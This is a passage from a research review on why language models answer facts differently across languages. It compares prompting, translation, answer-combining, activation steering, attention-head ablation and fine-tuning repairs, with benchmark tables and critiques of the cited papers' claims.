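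The biggest practical obstacle is finding people to do the labelling. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) notes that researchers often turn to models because they lack good human labels in several languages. But the work can be manageable. For *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), two native speakers per language checked 200 lines of model output in each of five languages. The speakers agreed well in every language, with a score of at least 0.80 after correcting for chance. Agreement between Gemini 3.5 Flash and the speakers was somewhat lower.

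Adjusting each language to its own average takes much less work, but it only shows how a text compares with others in the same language. Dudău and Sava (2021), in *Performing Multilingual Analysis With Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count 2015 (LIWC2015)*, recommend this kind of adjustment for a word-counting program, after comparing its results on the same texts in English, Dutch, Portuguese and Romanian. In the drought example, the adjustment would remove the false difference of 9 points, but it would also remove any real difference between the languages, because they would all end up with the same average.

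Human coders can also apply different standards in different languages. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), annotators were more likely to label Spanish tweets as sexist than English ones. The tweets may have differed, or Spanish grammar may have made the sexism more obvious. But the annotators also differed, since about 64% of those who labelled Spanish tweets came from Spanish-speaking countries, while only 24% of those who labelled English tweets came from English-speaking ones. If coders in one language are stricter, a correction based on their labels will carry that strictness into the results. Having some bilingual coders label texts in both languages would help reveal such a difference.

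## What reduces the dependence on language, and at what cost

Statistical corrections adjust a count after the model has made its errors, while other methods try to prevent the errors. The simplest preventive methods change only the question, the documents or the instructions, so they also work on closed commercial models. The rest change the model's activations or weights, which outsiders can do only if the weights are public.

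### Adding an English name

Liu and colleagues, who linked missed names to inconsistent answers, tried two ways of putting an English name into a question. In a Japanese question about the capital of France, one method replaced the country's Japanese name with "France", and the other kept the Japanese name and added "France" in brackets. Keeping both names worked better than replacing the name in all 12 models. It raised the average overlap of correct answers between two languages from 78% to 83% for Gemma 3 12B and from 39% to 55% for OLMo 2 13B. For the smallest OLMo model, replacing the name lowered the overlap from 27% to 24%.

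The benefit shrank as the multilingual models grew. With both names, accuracy rose by 7 points for Gemma 3 1B and 3 points for the 12B version. In the mostly English OLMo family, the benefit increased with size, from 4 points for the smallest model to 13 for the largest. A larger OLMo model has probably learned more facts in English, so it gains more once it recognises the name.

This repair adds only a few tokens, but someone has to supply the right English name. Liu and colleagues took the names from their dataset. A working system would have to look them up, and the names of obscure people, whom a model is most likely to miss, may have no standard English spelling.

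### Translating the question

Diskind and colleagues had models translate a question into English, answer it, and translate the answer back, all in one reply. They compared this with other methods on ECLeKTic and on CLIKE, a set of more general facts that also appear in the Wikipedia of the question's language.

| Method | Correct on ECLeKTic (%) | Correct on CLIKE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 38.4 | 54.6 |
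| Reason in the question language | 44.6 | 62.1 |
| Translate into English, answer, translate back | 47.6 | 66.2 |
| Choose a language after considering where the fact comes from | 53.1 | 70.4 |
| Combine 13 replies in the question language | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| Combine one reply from each of a fixed set of languages | 54.0 | 72.3 |
| Combine 13 replies, choosing a language each time | 59.3 | 75.0 |

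Translating into English helped most in languages where direct answers were poor. On CLIKE, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 67.2% in Japanese, but only from 64.4% to 70.5% in French. Letting the model choose which language to reason in did better still, even for questions asked in English. On ECLeKTic, the score for English questions was 49.2% when the model reasoned in English and 56.2% when it chose the language.

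Translation can garble the name a question depends on. A model translating a Japanese question about which company built the Preconsa district into English rendered the name as "Prikon district", then answered that it could find no information about it. When the model could choose the language, it identified the district as Spanish, restored the original spelling and named the right company.

In other cases the translation keeps the name, but the model gives a more generic answer in English. When asked in Italian where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz got his degree, the model answered the University of Buenos Aires when it worked in English and, correctly, the National University of La Plata when it worked in Spanish. When asked in Portuguese about a traditional drink called Gloriao, it answered "lemon zest" when it worked in English and, correctly, coffee when it worked in Portuguese.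 Diskind and colleagues picked these examples from cases where English failed and another language succeeded, so the examples show how translation goes wrong but not how often.

Translation also removes clues about where the user lives. Once a Korean question about the emergency number is translated into English, nothing in it suggests that the user lives in Korea.

### Combining answers from several languages

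Generating 13 replies takes roughly 13 times as much computation as generating one, plus the step that picks the final answer. Generating them all in one language is a poor use of that computation. On both sets of questions, 13 replies in the question language did worse than a single reply in a language the model chose.

The best method let the model choose a language for each of 13 replies, but it often failed to pick the right answer from them. At least one reply was right for 81.7% of the ECLeKTic questions, while the final answer was right for only 59.3%. Better selection could not close the whole gap, because 13 attempts will sometimes include a lucky guess. Even when all 13 replies were in the question language, at least one was right for 71.6% of the questions.

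A majority vote can also discard a fact that the model knows in only one or two languages. Diskind and colleagues tried a method that gives minority answers more consideration. With one reply per language, it scored 54.0% on ECLeKTic, compared with 53.4% for a simple vote, a difference too small to show which is better.

The replies in different languages have to be generated independently. When the model worked through several languages within a single reply, it kept its first answer 99% of the time, so the extra languages added computation with almost no benefit.

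### Translating documents

A system can translate documents in several languages into one language before the model reads them. Ki and colleagues cite earlier systems that translate everything into English or into the language of the question. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, translation into English improved one model's reports, but a poor translator greatly reduced its citation accuracy. Translating more or longer documents also takes more computation.

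Translation stops the model from using language to choose between contradictory documents, but models often fail to mention a contradiction even when all the documents are in the same language. Users may also find a translated source harder to check, so a system that translates should keep the original and show which language it was in.

### The language and amount of reasoning

For stored facts, the language a model reasons in seems to matter more than whether it reasons. In tests by Diskind and colleagues, consistency between languages was 49.8% when the model answered directly, 58.5% when it reasoned in the language of the question, and 70.8% when it chose which language to reason in.

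Longer reasoning has helped more in mathematics, where a model can work out an answer it has never seen. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2026) compares several methods on 250 school problems in English and ten other languages. The table gives the average accuracy of three Qwen 2.5 models.

| Method | 1.5B (%) | 7B (%) | 14B (%) |
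|---|---|---|---|
| Reason in the question language | 33.1 | 44.2 | 55.2 |
| Translate the question into English first | 33.4 | 46.4 | 57.6 |
| Train the model on long English reasoning | 37.6 | 55.9 | 75.6 |
| Train the model to agree across languages | 40.9 | 59.3 | 76.9 |

To train for agreement, Elhady and colleagues took 1,000 English problems and had the model translate them. The model then solved each problem 32 times in every language, and each solution earned a reward:

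reward = ln(share of all solutions, in every language, that reach the same answer)

If 70% of the solutions reach 12 and 10% reach 15, each solution that reaches 12 gets a reward of −0.36 and each that reaches 15 gets −2.30. Training makes the solutions with higher rewards more likely. It needs no answer key, but it will also reinforce a wrong answer if most of the solutions share it.

Training on long English reasoning did nearly as well for the largest model, but the replies used about three times as many tokens. The model also tended to reason in English before it replied in the user's language, so someone who reads only Thai could not check that reasoning. Training for agreement kept the reasoning in the user's language, but scores did not improve in every language. Swahili fell from 19.8% to 17.6% in the 7B model, and English fell from 52.4% to 50.3% in the smallest model.

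It is unclear how much of this applies to factual questions. Numbers are easy to compare across languages, but names need matching. Agreement across languages also can't supply a date that the model never learned.

### Steering activations

Most repairs try to make a model answer as well in other languages as it does in English. Manev instead tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in Bulgarian, German or Spanish. Many of the questions, such as the nationality of someone with two passports, had more than one right answer, so the aim was to change which answer the model preferred rather than to correct errors.

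Manev compared three methods. The first was a persona prompt, which told the model to answer from the perspective of people who speak the target language. The second was steering. Manev paired answers the model preferred in English with answers it preferred in the target language, computed a vector from the difference in activations, and added that vector while the model generated its reply. The third was an adapter, a small set of extra weights, trained on the same pairs to prefer the target-language answer. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon distance between the English and target-language answers, where 0 means identical.

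| Target language | No repair | Persona prompt | Steering | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.504 | 0.501 |
| German | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.458 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 | 0.462 |

The persona prompt was the simplest method and came closest to the target in all three languages, although none of the Spanish differences was statistically significant. The table covers the version of the experiment in which the two answers in each pair always differed. In a version that also allowed pairs of identical answers, both the prompt and steering moved the Spanish results slightly further from the target.

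Steering was harder to set up than the prompt or the adapters, and it did the most damage. Manev tried all 48 layers and 15 strengths to find the best setting for each language. On ordinary facts that needed no repair, one Spanish vector made the answers worse for 234 subjects and better for 58, and one Bulgarian vector made them worse for 182 and better for 36. The prompt and the adapters barely changed these answers.

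A different drawback of the persona prompt is that it also changes the model's advice. Manev gave the model everyday situations with one option typical of the target culture and one typical of English-speaking countries. The model chose the target culture's option 32.7% of the time without a repair and 86.0% with the persona prompt. Steering and the adapter barely changed the 32.7% rate. A user who wants only the facts as a German source would give them may not want different advice.

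Other changes to activations can improve accuracy in languages other than English, as RoSh did for true and false claims.

### Switching off attention heads

Attention heads are the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Ki and colleagues looked for heads that contribute to the preference for the question language, which they had measured with WALDO's contradictory articles. They scored each head by how much its influence shifted from one article's answer to the other's when the question changed language. In each of three open-weight models, they then switched off the eight highest-scoring heads by replacing their output with zeros or its average.

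Either way, the preference gap fell by an average of 4.8 points. Switching off eight random heads lowered it by 1.3 to 2.1 points, so only about 3 points seem specific to the chosen heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap fell from 63.0 to 55.9 points at best.

The repair had a larger effect on probabilities. The question's language changed the probability that Llama gave to the source-language answer by 29.9 points before the repair and 9.1 points after. The heads therefore affect how strongly the model favours one article, but usually not enough to change its answer. The method needs no training, but Ki and colleagues warn that switching off more heads could affect other behaviour.

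### Training on the same facts in 12 languages

To compare training methods, von Rad and colleagues built PolyFact, a set of nearly 60,000 facts in 12 languages, including Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. They drew about 100,000 candidate facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned each into a question with four options. After automatic and manual checks, 58,807 remained, of which 56,324 were for training and 2,039 for testing. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo 2 and the more multilingual Qwen 2.5, in four ways:

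- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model the right answer to each question, in each language separately.
- DCO trains the model to distribute its probability over the possible answers in the same way in every language. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026), which introduced the method, adds a penalty for drifting far from the original model.
- CM-Align uses the model's own English answers as the standard for the other languages.
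- GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. In this version, the model answers each question in all 12 languages and receives one reward for the whole set.

GRPO training gives the model 1 point for each right answer, 0 for a wrong option and −0.5 for anything that is not one of the options, plus 1 more if all 12 answers are right. The model answers each set of 12 questions eight times, and training favours the higher-scoring attempts. If its answers don't vary across the eight attempts, it learns nothing from that fact, so training concentrates on facts it answers inconsistently.

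The next table shows the original scores and how many points each method added. RankC measures how similarly the model ranks the options in different languages. The free-form test, KLAR, gives no options, and ten of its languages were not in the training data.

| Model and method | Accuracy, high-resource languages | Accuracy, low-resource languages | RankC | Free-form accuracy, trained languages | Free-form accuracy, new languages |
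|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, original | 46.7 | 37.5 | 57.3 | 24.6 | 13.3 |
| SFT | +4.1 | +3.7 | −0.6 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| DCO | +0.9 | +2.0 | +5.9 | +6.3 | +4.0 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +11.8 | +8.9 |
| GRPO | +2.7 | +1.4 | −0.1 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, original | 54.2 | 42.3 | 62.4 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| SFT | +6.9 | +5.8 | +3.3 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| DCO | +5.2 | +5.8 | +5.9 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
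| CM-Align | +2.9 | +1.8 | +1.1 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| GRPO | +5.2 | +3.4 | +1.6 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

SFT generally raised accuracy the most on questions like those in the training data. It did not make OLMo more consistent, which suggests that the model learned the answers in each language separately. SFT does not maximise consistency, as the paper's summary says, but Qwen's consistency rose by 3.3 points.

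DCO raised consistency the most in both models, but it did not help Qwen's free-form answers. Von Rad and colleagues suggest this may be because DCO mainly shifts probability between answers the model can already reach, which helps little when the question lists no options. Some of the added consistency came from giving the same wrong answer across languages. The share of facts that OLMo got right in all 12 languages rose from 1.7% to 6.4%, while the share with the same wrong answer in all 12 rose from 1.5% to 4.1%.

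GRPO transferred best to free-form answers in Qwen, and CM-Align transferred best in OLMo. English answers are probably a good standard for a model that is much stronger in English than in other languages. In OLMo, GRPO improved results in 15 of 17 languages and raised accuracy in Arabic from 7.9% to 20.7%. English rose by about 11 points, more than the average of 8.4 for the trained languages, so the average gap with English grew slightly. The paper says that GRPO narrowed the spread between strong and weak languages, but that is true only of relative gains.

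The improvements were mostly limited to this kind of question. On BMLAMA, another set of facts, no method raised accuracy by more than 3 points. On Global-MMLU, a harder test of general knowledge, Qwen's score in low-resource languages fell by 2.1 points after GRPO and 3.2 points after CM-Align.

Von Rad and colleagues continued training the original models on 235 million tokens, mostly from translated TED talks, and free-form accuracy in the trained languages fell by 7.5 points for OLMo and 8.8 for Qwen. They suggest that this training disrupted how the models write answers without removing the facts, since OLMo's multiple-choice scores barely changed.

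### Training a model to prefer one version

Fine-tuning almost eliminated the preference, which Ki and colleagues had reduced only slightly by switching off attention heads. They trained adapters for the same three models on a small part of the WALDO data. For English questions, the training made the models more likely to give the original fact from the source-language article and less likely to give the altered fact from the English article. For source-language questions, it reinforced the original fact.

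| Model | Gap before training (points) | Gap after training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 58.8 | 0.9 |

The largest reduction is from 63.0% to 1.5%, a relative reduction of about 98%. The paper describes it as "up to 61.5%", which is the difference in percentage points.

The gap closed because the models now followed the source-language article regardless of the question's language. Llama gave that article's version for 15.7% of English questions before training and 84.0% after. The original fact was always in the source-language article, so the models may just have learned to favor whichever article wasn't in English. Ki and colleagues re-ran the experiments with the two versions swapped, and the gap again fell below 5 points. This shows that training can work in either direction, but a better test would mix both arrangements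 so that neither language reliably indicates the right answer.

The method also needs someone to say which version is right, and in a real dispute that may be unknown. It also doesn't teach a model to report a conflict, because none of its target answers gives both versions. A model trained this way would be more consistent, but users in both languages could be left unaware that the sources disagree. Teaching it to report conflicts would require examples that give both versions and their sources, along with examples where the documents agree, so that it does not learn to report conflicts that don't exist.

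### Does the English answer win?

*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) argues that making a model represent different languages more similarly helps it transfer knowledge between them but makes it worse at giving answers that suit the local culture.

Some of these methods may increase the influence of English. CM-Align uses English as the standard. GRPO does not, but after GRPO training the number of neurons in OLMo that responded mainly to English rose by 38%, while the numbers for Bengali and Swahili fell by 36% and 31%. This is weak evidence of a loss for those languages. The method for identifying these neurons always labels 1% of all neurons as language-specific, so more for English means fewer for other languages, and von Rad and colleagues did not test what these neurons do.

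The standard that models are trained to match does not have to be English. Elhady and colleagues trained models to match either the English answers alone or the combined answers from all languages, with similar results. The 7B model gained 16.8 points with the English standard and 15.4 with the combined one, while the smallest model did slightly better with the combined standard. However, a combined standard still favours the answer given in most languages. If a model answers a question about Korea correctly only in Korean and gives the same wrong answer in the other languages, training for agreement will push the Korean answer towards the wrong one. This matters less for mathematics, where the right answer is the same everywhere.

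GRPO avoids this problem on PolyFact because it rewards answers that match Wikidata rather than the majority answer. It therefore needs a known right answer for every fact, and it inherits any errors and gaps in Wikidata.

Another reply is that models can distinguish shared facts from local answers. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* finds that knowledge transfers better in a model's middle layers, while local answers depend more on the deeper ones. Training could therefore align the middle layers and leave the deeper ones unchanged. The paper reports that this improves the balance but does not remove the trade-off. Manev's persona prompt also shows that a model can contain a local perspective that does not appear in its default answers, although Manev tested this on a model that had not had consistency training.

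The objection seems right for questions whose answers depend on the country, but much less convincing for facts such as where someone was born. Developers could limit consistency training to facts that are the same everywhere, but the model might still lose correct local answers. None of the tests in the PolyFact study was designed to measure that loss. Running LocQA before and after each kind of training would show how many correct local answers the model loses.
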